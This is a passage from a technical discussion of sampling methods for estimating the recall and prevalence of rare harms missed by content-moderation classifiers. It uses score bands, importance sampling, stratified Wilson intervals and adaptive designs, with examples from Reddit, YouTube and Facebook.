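Bands with equal numbers of comments worked better than bands covering equal ranges of score, probably because most comments score near zero, so equal ranges put nearly everything into the lowest band. The worst combinations of banding and allocation needed as many labels as a simple random sample.

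More bands would reduce the number of labels needed if the auditor knew the best allocation, but in practice more bands also require more pilot labels. Wei and colleagues varied the prevalence by changing how many annotators had to call a comment toxic, and found that when toxicity was rare, larger pilots helped but extra bands did not. For a fixed number of pilot labels, doubling the number of bands halves the labels in each, which makes each band's standard deviation harder to estimate.

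The imaginary items explain part of this difficulty. If 50 pilot labels contain no harm, adding one harmful and one benign item raises the band's estimated rate to 1 in 52, or 1.9%. In the 10-million-message audit, the true rate in the low band is 0.02%, more than 80 times lower. Clean bands therefore look much more alike and more harmful than they are, so the auditor gives them too many of the remaining labels.

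The bands at the top of the score range should also be narrower when the harm is very rare. With eight equal bands, the highest would hold 1,245,000 of the unflagged messages and mix the 100,000 most suspicious ones with many that are almost certainly benign. Even with the best allocation, eight equal bands would need about 36% more labels than the three unequal bands in the example to reach the same precision. Wei and colleagues based their advice to use equal bands on a harm that was 20 times as common.

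### Six Reddit forums

Wei and colleagues then used the method to estimate how many personal attacks moderators removed on Reddit. They chose six busy forums, or subreddits, and collected up to 100,000 comments from each, using discussions from December 2022. They trained RoBERTa on personal attacks from a seventh forum, r/changemyview, and used its scores to divide each forum's visible comments into eight equal bands. They had 50 comments labelled in each band, or 400 per forum.

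The bands were equal in size and received equal numbers of labels, so the estimated rate of attacks is the share of the 400 comments that were attacks. Recall is the share of comments removed, divided by the sum of that share and the estimated rate. The number of attacks in the table was calculated from the published percentages.

| Forum | Attacks in 400 labels | Comments removed | Estimated recall | Published 95% interval |
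|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 28 | 0.77% | 9.9% | 9.2% to 10.7% |
| r/AskReddit | 19 | 0.70% | 12.9% | 11.9% to 14.1% |
| r/wow | 17 | 0.75% | 15.0% | 13.6% to 16.6% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 16 | 0.89% | 18.2% | 16.9% to 19.8% |
| r/sex | 12 | 2.06% | 40.7% | 37.9% to 43.9% |
| r/legaladvice | 6 | 7.65% | 83.6% | 81.4% to 86.0% |

These recall estimates are upper bounds because Wei and colleagues could not read the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly removed personal attack. This matters most for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only one in ten of its removed comments were attacks, its recall would be 34%. The low figure for r/politics is still informative, because counting removals more strictly could only lower it.

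The estimates also cover all moderation, since the data did not show whether software or a person removed each comment. The Act's duty covers only automated tools, although Wei and colleagues suggest that legislators could extend it to all moderation.

### Recalculating the intervals

The published intervals are too narrow for 400 labels. On r/legaladvice, Wei and colleagues give the rate of attacks among visible comments as 1.25% to 1.75%. An ordinary exact binomial interval for six attacks in 400 labels runs from about 0.55% to 3.2%, and gives a recall of 70% to 93%. The same calculation widens the interval for every forum:

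| Forum | Published interval for recall | Recalculated interval |
|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 9% to 11% | 7% to 14% |
| r/AskReddit | 12% to 14% | 9% to 20% |
| r/wow | 14% to 17% | 10% to 23% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 17% to 20% | 12% to 28% |
| r/sex | 38% to 44% | 28% to 57% |
| r/legaladvice | 81% to 86% | 70% to 93% |

The recalculation assumes that each forum's 400 labels come from a simple random sample, that the labels are correct, that the share of comments removed is known exactly, and that every removed comment was an attack. Sampling within bands should make the true uncertainty somewhat smaller, but it cannot explain the gap. Even if all six attacks in r/legaladvice came from one band, which would give the lowest variance, the margin on the rate of attacks would be about ±1.1 percentage points, compared with the published ±0.25.

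The paper's own sample-size estimates also imply wider intervals than the paper reports. Wei and colleagues calculate that an auditor using score bands would need 5,027 labels to measure the rate on r/legaladvice to within 20%, assuming a true rate of 1.25%. A margin of 20% on 1.25% is ±0.25 percentage points, the same margin they report from 400 labels. Scaling their estimate down to 400 labels gives about ±0.9 points.

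With the wider intervals, some comparisons between the forums no longer hold. There were 28 personal attacks in 400 comments on r/politics and 19 in 400 on r/AskReddit, a difference chance could easily produce. Wei and colleagues' claim that the data show conclusively that r/politics has the biggest problem with personal attacks is therefore too strong. The recall estimate for r/legaladvice is still clearly higher than the others, although its off-topic removals may explain why.

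Labelling errors add uncertainty that neither set of intervals includes. In a check on 100 comments, two people disagreed about the labels of four. At that rate they would disagree about 16 comments in 400, more than the total number of attacks found on r/legaladvice.

The study's main practical conclusion, that Reddit could feasibly report recall, holds despite these problems. The labelling went at about 600 comments an hour, so the 5,027 labels for r/legaladvice would take one person a little over eight hours. Wei and colleagues' estimates for all six forums add up to about 13,500 labels, or 23 hours. Longer items or rarer harms would take much more time.

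An auditor who wants a better interval from banded samples could use the beta-binomial method from the TREC section, but its recommended prior can distort the estimates when there are many bands. The prior adds half a harmful item to each band. With eight bands, it adds four hypothetical attacks to the six real ones on r/legaladvice, which raises the average estimated rate from 1.5% to about 2.5% and lowers estimated recall from 84% to about 76%. When every band has the same sampling rate, as on Reddit, the auditor can avoid this by pooling the labels into one sample. With a Neyman allocation the rates differ, so the auditor would need a weaker prior in each band and should first simulate how often the resulting intervals contain the true recall.

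## YouTube and Facebook: sampling high-scoring items more often

An auditor can set each item's chance of selection according to its score, rather than giving every item in a score band the same chance. Suspicious items then make up a larger share of the sample than of the collection, and the auditor weights the labels to correct for this. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019), a post on a blog by Google data scientists, explains how YouTube used it to measure how common rule-breaking videos were. Liu notes that a uniform sample often contained no examples of the rarer kinds of violation.

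YouTube used this method to estimate prevalence. It can also be applied to the items a detector didn't flag to estimate the number of missed harms, and therefore recall.

### Drawing unevenly and weighting back

Let p(v) be item v's share of whatever the auditor is measuring. If every item counts equally, p(v) = 1/N. If the auditor is measuring views, p(v) is the item's share of all views. Let f(v) be 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it is benign. The harmful share is then

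μ = Σ p(v) × f(v)

The auditor draws n items, and on each draw item v has probability q(v) of being chosen. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) × Σ f(vᵢ) × p(vᵢ)/q(vᵢ)

An item drawn at three times its natural rate counts for a third as much. To see that the estimate is right on average, take a single draw. Item v comes up with probability q(v) and contributes f(v) × p(v)/q(v), so the average contribution is

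Σ q(v) × f(v) × p(v)/q(v) = Σ f(v) × p(v) = μ

Because q cancels, even a poorly chosen sampling rule doesn't bias the result, as long as every harmful item has some chance of being selected.

The choice of q does change the variance:

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × (Σ f p²/q − μ²)

Liu's post has 1/N in place of 1/n, which is a misprint. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) give the correct form.

### Why the square root matters

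If q were proportional to p × f, the auditor would draw only harmful items and the variance would be zero, but this requires knowing which items are harmful. In practice, the auditor can use a classifier's score instead. Let g be the share of items at a given score that are harmful. For any sampling rule that depends on the score, g can replace f in the variance formula, and the auditor chooses the q's to minimize Σ g p²/q while keeping their sum equal to 1.

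At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one item to another cannot help, so the derivative, −g p²/q², must be the same for every item. That happens when

q ∝ p × √g

An item that is four times as likely to be harmful should therefore be drawn twice as often. Sampling in direct proportion to the chance of harm seems more natural, but it gains nothing over a uniform sample. Substituting each rule into the sum shows why:

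- Uniform sampling, q = p: Σ g p²/p = Σ g p = μ
- In proportion to g, q = p g/μ: Σ g p² × μ/(p g) = μ × Σ p = μ
- In proportion to √g: (Σ p √g)², which is smaller than μ unless every score has the same rate of harm

The table shows the size of the effect for the previous section's three bands of unflagged messages, which have harm rates of 12%, 0.67% and 0.02%. It assumes 2,000 labels on unflagged messages and 400 on flagged ones. The margins of error are normal approximations for planning.

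| Sampling rule | High band labels | Middle band labels | Low band labels | Harms found on average | Margin on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20 | 181 | 1,799 | 4 | ±24 points |
| Proportional to g | 1,200 | 600 | 200 | 148 | ±24 points |
| Proportional to √g | 286 | 607 | 1,106 | 39 | ±13 points |

Sampling in proportion to g finds 37 times as many harms as uniform sampling, but the estimate is no more precise. The low band gets about 200 labels, each standing for 44,800 messages. About 96% of the time, none of the labeled messages in that band is harmful, and the estimate leaves out the band's 2,000 missed harms. The rest of the time, each harm found there adds 44,800 to the estimate, although the true value is 20,000.

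This result applies to calibrated scores, which equal the actual rate of harm. Raw scores are usually more compressed. Developers who train a classifier on a rare harm often add harmful examples or remove benign ones, which inflates the scores. If they made half the training examples harmful in this case, the odds of harm would look about 500 times higher than they are, and the three bands would score roughly 0.99, 0.77 and 0.10. The top band's score would be only about 10 times the bottom band's, even though its true rate of harm is more than 500 times as high.

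Sampling in proportion to those raw scores gives a margin of about ±14 points, close to the best possible, because the compression happens to have much the same effect as taking the square root. If a team calibrated the scores and still sampled in proportion to them, the margin would return to ±24 points. A different training mix would distort the scores differently, so it is safer to calibrate them first and then sample in proportion to their square roots.

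### Repairs for real data

To calibrate, the auditor needs past labels and the matching scores. Liu describes two ways to turn these into g. The auditor can fit a smooth curve, such as a logistic regression, which extends the pattern at high scores down to low scores where past samples contained few harms. Or the auditor can divide the scores into buckets and use the observed rate in each, but then a bucket with no past harms gets a rate of zero, and the square-root rule would never sample it again. If the past labels came from an uneven sample, the auditor has to weight them in the fit. Past labels also go out of date, since people who post banned videos learn what the classifier misses.

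The safeguard is to mix in some uniform sampling:

q_λ = λ × p + (1 − λ) × q

Because q_λ is at least λ × p for every item, no weight p/q_λ can exceed 1/λ. For rare harms, the variance therefore cannot be much more than 1/λ times that of a uniform sample, however bad the scores are. With λ = 0.5, the worst case is about as precise as a uniform sample with half as many labels. Hesterberg (1995) proposed this mixture in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* and generally used λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

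In the example, adding a 10% uniform share to the square-root rule raises the variance by less than 1%. If the low band's rate were wrongly estimated as zero, the band would still get about 180 labels from the uniform share. An equal mix of uniform sampling and sampling in proportion to g gives a margin of ±14 points, compared with ±24 for either method alone.

Post-stratification removes another source of error. The low band should get 1,106 labels on average, but random draws might give it 1,070 or 1,140, and the basic estimate takes no account of the difference. The post-stratified estimate divides the harms found at each score by the labels actually collected there:

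μ̂ = Σ (share of items at score s) × (harmful labels at s) / (all labels at s)

This is the same weighted sum as for score bands, so the best rule becomes the Neyman allocation, which uses √(g(1 − g)) instead of √g. The two rules are nearly the same when harm is rare.

The correction matters most when some verdicts are late. Platforms tend to review the highest-scoring items first, so the missing verdicts are mostly for low-scoring items. Suppose half the low band's verdicts have not arrived, leaving about 1,447 of the 2,000. If the auditor divides the weighted total by 1,447, the estimate of missed harms rises from 20,000 to about 26,300 on average, and recall appears to be 53% instead of 60%. Post-stratification avoids this error if, among items with the same score, harmful and benign ones are equally likely to be missing verdicts. It doesn't correct the error that arises if harmful videos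 take longer to judge because reviewers must complete extra steps. In that case, Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

The formulas also assume sampling with replacement, so the same item can come up more than once. This matters little for private messages but more for samples of views, where a video with 1% of all views should appear about 20 times in 2,000 draws. Software that picks each video at most once would under-represent it. Liu suggests splitting popular videos into several identical copies before sampling, or letting the sample size vary and drawing each video's number of appearances from a Poisson distribution.

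### The low-scoring items

Importance sampling saves labels by taking fewer where harm is unlikely, so the auditor knows least about the largest part of the collection. In the square-root design, as with the Neyman allocation, the items labeled in the low band usually include no harms. Suppose the auditor finds 34 harms among 286 labeled items in the high band, four among 607 in the middle band and none in the low band. If the 30,000 flagged harms are treated as known, estimated recall is 63%, with a normal interval of 55% to 73%. If the auditor had found one harm in the low band's sample, the estimate would be 54%, with an interval of 41% to 78%.

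The clean result looks far more certain than the other one because the normal formula assigns no variance to a group with a clean sample, as in the TREC searches. Here that group accounts for more than half of the true variance.

Liu found the same failure in a simulation with 1,000 labels. When the labels from the low-risk group included no violations, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small. Even with 10,000 labels and 6.7 violations expected from that group, about a third of samples had five or fewer, which made the standard error at least 9% too small. In a second set of 4,000 simulations, with five groups resembling YouTube's data, normal intervals covered the true rate poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 labels.

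Liu also tried the Jeffreys interval, which uses the same half-item prior that Webber recommended for the TREC searches. It covered the true rate too rarely in small samples, and when it missed, it tended to be too high, because the prior pulls every group's rate towards 50%. The stratified Wilson interval worked best. It covered the true rate slightly more than 95% of the time, and at about 25,000 labels, when it missed, it was too high roughly as often as it was too low.

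A Wilson interval for a single proportion contains every candidate rate that the sample does not contradict, and it calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. A clean sample thus still has an upper limit above zero. Yan and Su (2010), in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, extended it to several groups. With W_h for band h's share of the items, p_h for its observed rate of harm, n_h for its labels and v_h = p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h, the steps are:

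1. Replace the usual 1.96 with z = 1.96 × √(Σ W_h² v_h) / Σ W_h √v_h. This is smaller, because the errors in all the bands are unlikely to be large and in the same direction.
2. Calculate a Wilson interval for each band with that z: (p_h + z²/2n_h ± z√(v_h + z²/4n_h²)) / (1 + z²/n_h).
3. Multiply the ends of each interval by W_h and add them up.

For the sample with no harms in the low band, z is 1.42. The results are:

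| Method | Missed harms | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10,900 to 24,700 | 55% to 73% |
| Stratified Wilson | 12,400 to 42,900 | 41% to 71% |

Both intervals contain the true values of 20,000 missed harms and 60% recall, but the Wilson interval allows for harms that could remain in a low band whose sample contained none. One free tool for the calculation is the R function *ci_prop_wilson_strata*. The auditor has to enter each band's share of the collection as its weight, because the function otherwise uses its own weights.

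Liu reports that the combined method more than tripled the number of violating videos in YouTube's samples and narrowed the intervals by over 30%. By 2021 YouTube was drawing thousands of views a day from four score bands and a fifth group of videos with no score, according to Barnett's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), a review that Google commissioned from an MIT statistician. Each day YouTube used the violation rates of the previous 90 days to decide how many views to label from each group. Each day's estimate used only new labels, which avoids the bias that comes from reusing a pilot sample. Barnett suggested checking whether a 30-day window would track changes better.

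Barnett's illustrative figures have the same weakness. The lowest-risk band holds 80% of views and a fifth of the violations, and it gets 2,098 of the day's 4,000 labels. At a violation rate of 0.05%, those labels contain about one violation on average and none on 35% of days. On days with none, the normal standard error is about 30% too small. YouTube's published figure pools labels from a whole quarter, which at Barnett's rates would include roughly 95 violations from that band, enough for a reliable interval. Its estimate for early 2021 was 0.18% of views, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. Someone auditing a detector once, with 2,000 labels, cannot pool labels over time.

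### Upper bounds when no harm turns up

The rule of three needs an adjustment for a weighted sample. If n draws contain no harm, the chance of drawing a harmful item was probably below 3/n. But the auditor may have been drawing some harmful items at less than their natural rate. If no item's weight p/q exceeds w, the harmful share is at most w times the chance of drawing harm, so the ceiling at 95% confidence is

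μ ≤ 3w/n

In the square-root design, the largest weight is about 1.6, so 2,000 clean labels would still allow up to about 24,300 missed harms, compared with 14,900 for a uniform sample. Favouring suspicious items improves the estimate when the scores are informative, but it weakens the guarantee against harms that the classifier cannot recognise. Drawing a share λ of the sample uniformly keeps the ceiling on missed harms, as a share of items, at or below 3/(λn).

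Large platforms often draw samples that contain no violations. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2020) describes a network that labels roughly 1,000 items a day for each of hundreds of policies. Some violations have a prevalence of 0.01% to 0.001%. At 0.01%, a uniform sample of 1,000 would contain a violation only about one day in ten, and many days yield none even when the network samples suspicious items more often. The paper doesn't name the network, but all six researchers worked at Facebook, so it is very probably Facebook's own.

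For such rare violations, Facebook reports an upper bound that should be below the true prevalence only 2.5% of the time. It previously used bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the labelled items and measures how much the results vary. If the labelled items include no violations, the new samples don't either, so the bootstrapped upper bound is zero.

The first replacement, the bucketed beta-binomial, works like this:

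1. Cut the scores into K buckets of equal width, usually five to ten, and record each bucket's share of all items, w_k.
2. Start each bucket with 1/K of an imaginary harmful item and 1/K of a benign one.
3. Add the real labels. If the new totals are a_k harmful and b_k benign, the bucket's average rate is m_k = a_k/(a_k + b_k), with variance s_k² = m_k(1 − m_k)/(a_k + b_k + 1).
4. Report the upper bound Σ w_k m_k + 1.96 × √(Σ w_k² s_k²).

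The calculation is simple enough to run as a database query. Dividing the imaginary items by K also avoids the distortion in the Reddit example, because the imaginary items then add up to one harmful and one benign item however many buckets there are.

That light prior gives a fairly optimistic bound when the labels from a large bucket include no harms. For the low band above, with no harms in 1,106 labels and K = 3, the bound is about 11,900 missed harms, compared with 24,300 under the rule of three. It is lower because the model assumes that very low rates are likely, whereas the rule of three holds for any rate.

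The second method uses a Gaussian process, a model in which nearby buckets have similar rates. On the model's internal scale, the correlation between any two of the 100 buckets falls to 0.61 when their scores differ by 0.1 and to about 0.01 when they differ by 0.3. The model can therefore use labels from nearby buckets to estimate the rate in a bucket that has none. The method draws thousands of plausible curves that fit the labels, calculates the prevalence for each and takes the 97.5th percentile as the upper bound. This shows in more detail where the violations are, but it assumes that the harm rate changes smoothly with the score.

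Torabi and colleagues tested all three methods on two policies, drawing 1,000 simulated samples at each sample size. They used the network's real scores and treated experts' estimates of the harm rate at each score as the true rates.

| True prevalence | Two new methods | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | Bound too low close to 2.5% of the time above 20,000 labels | Bound too low more often than 2.5%, and far too low with fewer than 20,000 labels |
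| 0.26% | Inaccurate at 30,000 labels, accurate at 50,000 | Needs at least 100,000 labels |

The more common violation needed more labels, although uniform sampling would need more for the rarer one. Its harm rate varied much more with the score, which Torabi and colleagues give as the main difference between the two policies. Thirty thousand labels is also the most the network can normally use, because it pools at most 30 days of data so that it can still detect sudden changes. The new methods were therefore reliable in practice for only one of the two policies. Neither test covers a prevalence of 0.001%, at which a uniform sample of 30,000 would contain a violation less than a third of the time.

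Facebook's owner, Meta, publishes bounds of this kind. Its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) gives the prevalence of terrorist propaganda on Facebook in late 2021 as "at most 0.05%" of views. Such a figure can fall from one quarter to the next just because reviewers labelled more items, so a fall does not reliably show that the harm is declining.

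### From prevalence to recall

If the sample covers only unflagged items, μ̂ is the elusion and can be used directly in the recall formula from the first section. The upper bound on prevalence then gives the lower bound on recall.

If the sample covers the whole collection, the harms the detector flagged are already in the total, and

recall = share of items flagged × precision / prevalence

For the 10 million messages, recall is 0.4% × 75% / 0.5% = 60%. Confusing the two kinds of prevalence can give an impossible recall, such as the 150% that comes from dividing the 30,000 flagged harms by the 20,000 in the unflagged pile.

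Platforms rarely publish the figures needed for either calculation. Meta reports how many items it acted on, and Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how it estimates the share of those decisions that were correct. Meta also reports prevalence, but measures it in views rather than items, so it can't go into the same formula as the other two figures.

Meta's "proactive rate" is the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before a user reported it. This is not recall, because it leaves out hateful posts that nobody found or reported. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, put the rate for hate speech at over 97%. Rosen, then a Facebook vice president, acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

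Leaked documents from the same year contained an estimate much closer to recall. According to Citi Newsroom's account of a Wall Street Journal report, an internal assessment in March 2021 estimated that the posts removed by Facebook's automated systems accounted for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. Both figures could be correct, because software might find nearly all the posts that Facebook removes even if Facebook removes little of the hate speech that people see. The lower figure leaves out posts that software sent to human reviewers or showed to fewer people, and Rosen argued that judging the company by removals alone ignored those measures.

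### Counting views instead of items

Some press reports of the leak did not distinguish views from posts. The Next Web (2021), for example, wrote that Facebook acted on 3% to 5% of hate "content". Recall by views can differ greatly from recall by posts. Suppose a detector flags 30,000 of 50,000 harmful posts, so its recall by posts is 60%. If the flagged posts would have had 10 views each and the missed ones get 100, its recall by views is 300,000 out of 2.3 million, or 13%. If the flagged posts would have had 100 views each and the missed ones get 10, it is 94%.

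Facebook's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) justifies counting views by arguing that content does harm when people see it. In a sample of views, a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to appear as one seen once. Counting views is a sensible way to measure exposure to posts on a public feed, but it works less well for rare, severe harms. A credible threat sent to one person has only one view, so a sample of views will almost never include it.

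Exposure also differs from a detector's misses. Facebook lists four reasons why people see harmful content: software or users catch it late, it is waiting for review, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody catches it. Only the last is clearly a failure to find the harm. To estimate recall from a sample of views, an auditor must check whether the detector ever flagged each harmful item and decide whether a flag that came after a million views counts as a success.

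Views observed before removal are a particularly bad basis for measuring recall, because they penalise a detector for removing posts quickly. Suppose the detector removes each of its 30,000 posts after one view, while the 20,000 missed posts get 100 views each. Its recall by observed views is 1.5%. If it waited until every flagged post had 100 views, its recall would rise to 60%. The auditor has to estimate how many views the removed posts would have had if they had stayed up, or test the detector on past posts that stayed up long enough to get those views.

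One set of labels can in principle be used for both measures, since only p changes in the weight p/q. But a sample drawn by views may be very poor for counting items. A post seen 10 times is 10,000 times less likely to be drawn than one seen 100,000 times, so it gets 10,000 times the weight if drawn, and a post with no views can never be drawn. In an example from Hesterberg, a design that cut the variance of the estimate of a small probability by a factor of 37 multiplied the variance of the estimate of an ordinary average by 1,433. An auditor who needs both measures can draw part of the sample by views and part by items, and calculate every weight from the combined chance of selection.

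## Experiments that choose each label from the labels before it

The best sampling odds depend on how common harm is at each detector score, which an auditor usually learns only from the labels. YouTube estimates those rates from 90 days of earlier labels, but someone auditing a detector for the first time has no earlier labels. With adaptive sampling, the auditor estimates the rates during the audit, using the labels from each batch to decide where to draw the next one. In experiments, this has greatly reduced the error of F1 estimates. There is much less evidence for recall, and few of the experiments measured how often confidence intervals contain the true value.

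### How the loop works

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, set out a general version of the loop:

1. Use the detector's scores to guess each item's chance of being harmful.
2. Turn the guesses into sampling odds that favour the items most useful for the estimate. For recall, these are the likely harms.
3. Draw a batch with those odds. Record each item's importance-sampling weight, calculated from this batch's odds.
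4. Have people label the batch.
5. Update the guesses and return to step 2 until the labelling budget runs out.
6. Combine the batches, with every label keeping its weight from step 3:

recall ≈ total weight of the flagged harms / total weight of all the harms

Changing the odds midway does not bias the estimated numbers of harms, because the auditor sets the odds for each batch before seeing its labels. The weights then correct for those odds as in ordinary importance sampling, so the estimate from each draw is right on average whatever the earlier batches contained. The errors behave like a gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets, which stay fair even if the gambler bases each stake on past results. Statisticians call such a series a martingale, and Marchant and Rubinstein use this property to prove that the estimate approaches the true value as labels accumulate. In small samples,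 the recall estimate is still somewhat biased because it is a ratio, as in the TREC searches.

Each message's weight depends on its chance of being drawn at the time, so the auditor must not recalculate it when the odds change. For example, a harmful message drawn in the first batch at the uniform rate has a weight of 1. If the auditor then makes similar messages ten times as likely to be drawn, later ones get a weight of 0.1, but the first message keeps its weight of 1. Cutting that weight to 0.1 as well would undercount harms on average, because the auditor raises the odds wherever early harms turned up.

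The auditor should also fix the total number of labels in advance, because stopping when the estimate looks good brings back the problem of repeated looks.

### Needle in a Haystack

Marchant and Rubinstein calculate how precise a recall estimate from such a loop could ever be. If the sampling odds were perfect, the standard error with n labels would be

2 × recall × (1 − recall) / √n

With perfect odds, 2,400 labels would give a margin of about ±2 percentage points for the detector with 60% recall. A uniform sample of the whole collection would give ±28 points, and the three score bands gave ±13. A real audit cannot reach the ±2 limit, because setting perfect odds requires knowing which items are harmful. Some error remains even then, because the split between flagged and missed harms in the sample varies by chance. Sampling flagged and unflagged items separately removes this source of error.

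The experiments used seven collections that were already labelled. The researchers hid the labels and revealed them only for sampled items. Four of the collections consist of pairs of records that may describe the same thing, such as a product listed by two shops. One of these has 53,753 pairs and only about 50 matches, so labelling 2,000 pairs chosen uniformly at random would turn up about two matches. The most unbalanced collection has 3,381 non-matches for every match. The other three collections cover card fraud, insurance claims and the sentiment of tweets, and the tweets are split about equally between the two classes.

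The main measure was F1, the number of flagged harms divided by the average of the number of flagged items and the number of harms. Marchant and Rubinstein compared their method with uniform sampling, stratified sampling in proportion to group size, importance sampling with fixed odds, and their own earlier adaptive method. They repeated each simulated audit 1,000 times. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest or joint-lowest mean squared error on six of the seven collections. On the product pairs, uniform and stratified sampling had at least ten times its error. The adaptive methods had little advantage over fixed odds when the classifier's scores were accurate to begin with.

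An F1 result can make a method look better at measuring recall than it is. If an audit of the 10 million messages finds only half the missed harms, estimated recall rises from 60% to 75%, but F1 rises only from 67% to 75%. F1 changes less because its denominator includes the number of flagged items, which the auditor already knows.

Marchant and Rubinstein measured recall only as part of precision-recall curves, which show both measures at many score cutoffs. They estimated these curves for two of the record-matching collections, with 5,000 labels each. The adaptive method's combined error in precision and recall was 10 to 100 times lower than that of uniform sampling, but fixed-odds importance sampling did nearly as well. For accuracy, the adaptive method's error after 1,000 labels was at least ten times lower than that of uniform sampling on three collections. All these results are average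 errors. Marchant and Rubinstein give a formula for approximate confidence regions but don't test their coverage.

### F1 from fewer than 300 labels

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) used much smaller samples in *Low-Shot Validation*. They treated each of ImageNet's 1,000 image categories as a separate yes-or-no task, in which about one image in 1,000 belonged to the category. Their largest test collection had more than a million images. They also used a set of 50,000 ImageNet images and a set of about 96,000 wildlife photographs, roughly 20 per species.

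The method starts with a batch of ten labels and doubles the batch size each time. After each batch, it fits a curve that converts the classifier's scores into probabilities that an image belongs to the category, then uses the curve to set the odds of sampling each image in the next batch. On the million-image collection, fewer than 100 labels brought the mean squared error of the F1 estimate below 0.01, a typical error of less than 10 percentage points. The method was more accurate than the alternatives up to about 600 labels on that collection, 300 on the smaller ImageNet set and 100 on the wildlife photographs. The alternatives included importance sampling with uncorrected scores and labelling only the highest-scoring images.

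Labels chosen to test one model were also useful for testing others, and reusing them at most doubled the mean squared error. Reusing labels could therefore help an auditor who has to compare several detectors.

These results are for F1 alone. The formulas also cover recall and precision, but Poms and colleagues reported no experiments on either. They compared their variance estimate with the actual variation over ten repeated runs, and the two agreed closely, although the estimate was slightly too low in the smallest samples. This check is useful, but it doesn't show how often an interval would contain the true F1, let alone the true recall.

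### A fixed design that can beat an adaptive one

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, Amazon, January 2026) suggests that good sampling odds chosen in advance can work better than odds learned from earlier labels. It tests a fixed design that splits items into groups and gives each group labels in proportion to its size. Within each group, the design favours items about which the classifier is uncertain.

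The experiments measured the misclassification rate (one minus accuracy), not recall or F1. One test used 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and the classifier got 0.99% of them wrong. The fixed designs drew each image with probability proportional to the classifier's uncertainty raised to the power 0.25 or 0.5. The adaptive method was Marchant and Rubinstein's. The table converts the published mean squared errors into typical errors, in percentage points.

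| Design | 100 labels | 600 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Importance sampling, power 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Importance sampling, power 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Groups and importance sampling, power 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Groups and importance sampling, power 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Adaptive importance sampling | 0.31 | 0.12 |

With 100 uniformly sampled labels, the typical error is as large as the rate itself. The adaptive method is about three times as accurate. It also beats both fixed designs when they use a power of 0.25, the setting in the paper's main comparison. But in the appendix, when the fixed designs use the square root, both do slightly better than the adaptive method at every budget from 100 to 600 labels.

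The second comparison with adaptive methods used 285 breast cancer cases, seven of which the classifier got wrong. With 50 labels, uniform sampling had a mean squared error 1.65 times that of the fixed grouped design and 1.22 times that of adaptive importance sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro report only average error and did not test the coverage of intervals.

Fixed sampling probabilities are also easier to use when an outside team labels everything at once, because an adaptive audit can't draw the next batch until the previous one is labeled.

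### When the design stops looking

The main danger of adaptive sampling is that a few early labels can steer the audit away from undiscovered harms. Suppose a new scam adds 20,000 harmful messages to the lowest of the three score bands, because neither the detector nor the second classifier recognises it. The detector now misses 40,000 harms, so its recall is 30,000 out of 70,000, or 43%.

The auditor has 2,000 labels for unflagged messages and uses the first 500 on a uniform sample. About 450 of these fall in the low band, and there is a 33% chance that none is harmful. If the auditor then sets the band's harm rate to zero, the remaining labels all go to the other two bands. The estimate can include only 18,000 of the 40,000 missed harms, so as labels are added, estimated recall settles near 62.5% and the interval shrinks around that wrong figure.

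Keeping a very small chance of drawing from the low band makes the estimate right on average, but a single audit will still usually be wrong. The next table shows what happens if the auditor draws part of the remaining 1,500 labels uniformly from all unflagged messages and the rest from the two higher bands. The table assumes the odds do not change again.

| Uniform share | Later labels in the low band | Chance that none is harmful | Missed harms that each find adds to the estimate |
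|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 97% | 498,000 |
| 10% | 135 | 72% | 49,800 |
| 40% | 540 | 27% | 12,450 |

When only 1% of labels are drawn uniformly, nearly every audit overstates recall, and the rare exception overestimates the number of missed harms by hundreds of thousands. Raising the share to 40% makes an audit much more likely to find a harm in the low band and gives that harm a much smaller weight in the estimate. An adaptive design can then send more labels to the low band. When the scores are good, the larger share increases variance only modestly. In the original example, without the scam, 40% uniform sampling raises the variance of the missed-harm estimate by about 9% compared with the square-root rule alone.

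Marchant and Rubinstein's main guard is weaker than this. They add a small floor to their formula so that every item that could affect the estimate has some chance of selection. For an unflagged item, the formula multiplies that floor by the model's estimated chance of harm, so an item that the model rates as almost certainly benign still has almost no chance of selection. The version they tested also draws unflagged items in proportion to the estimated chance of harm instead of its square root, and this rule works poorly while most labels are still unknown. Their proof that the design becomes optimal requires labelling to continue until every item has a label. They suggest that anyone who plans to reuse the labels for a different measure mix in uniform sampling, and an auditor looking for unknown harms has an equally good reason to do so.

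Poms and colleagues prevent estimated chances from reaching zero and, in the early batches, blend the fitted curve with one based on the classifier's own predictions. This keeps a handful of labels from changing the odds too sharply, but it also slows learning. They also restrict sampling to the highest-scoring items, which removes much of the protection. The limit starts at six times the number of flagged items and grows with each batch. For the 10 million messages, it would reach 720,000 by the fifth batch, after 310 labels in total, and no message in the low band could yet be sampled. They accept that this can miss false negatives, because it greatly reduces the error of F1 in small samples. The restriction is poorly suited to an audit of recall, since the auditor is trying to count those false negatives.

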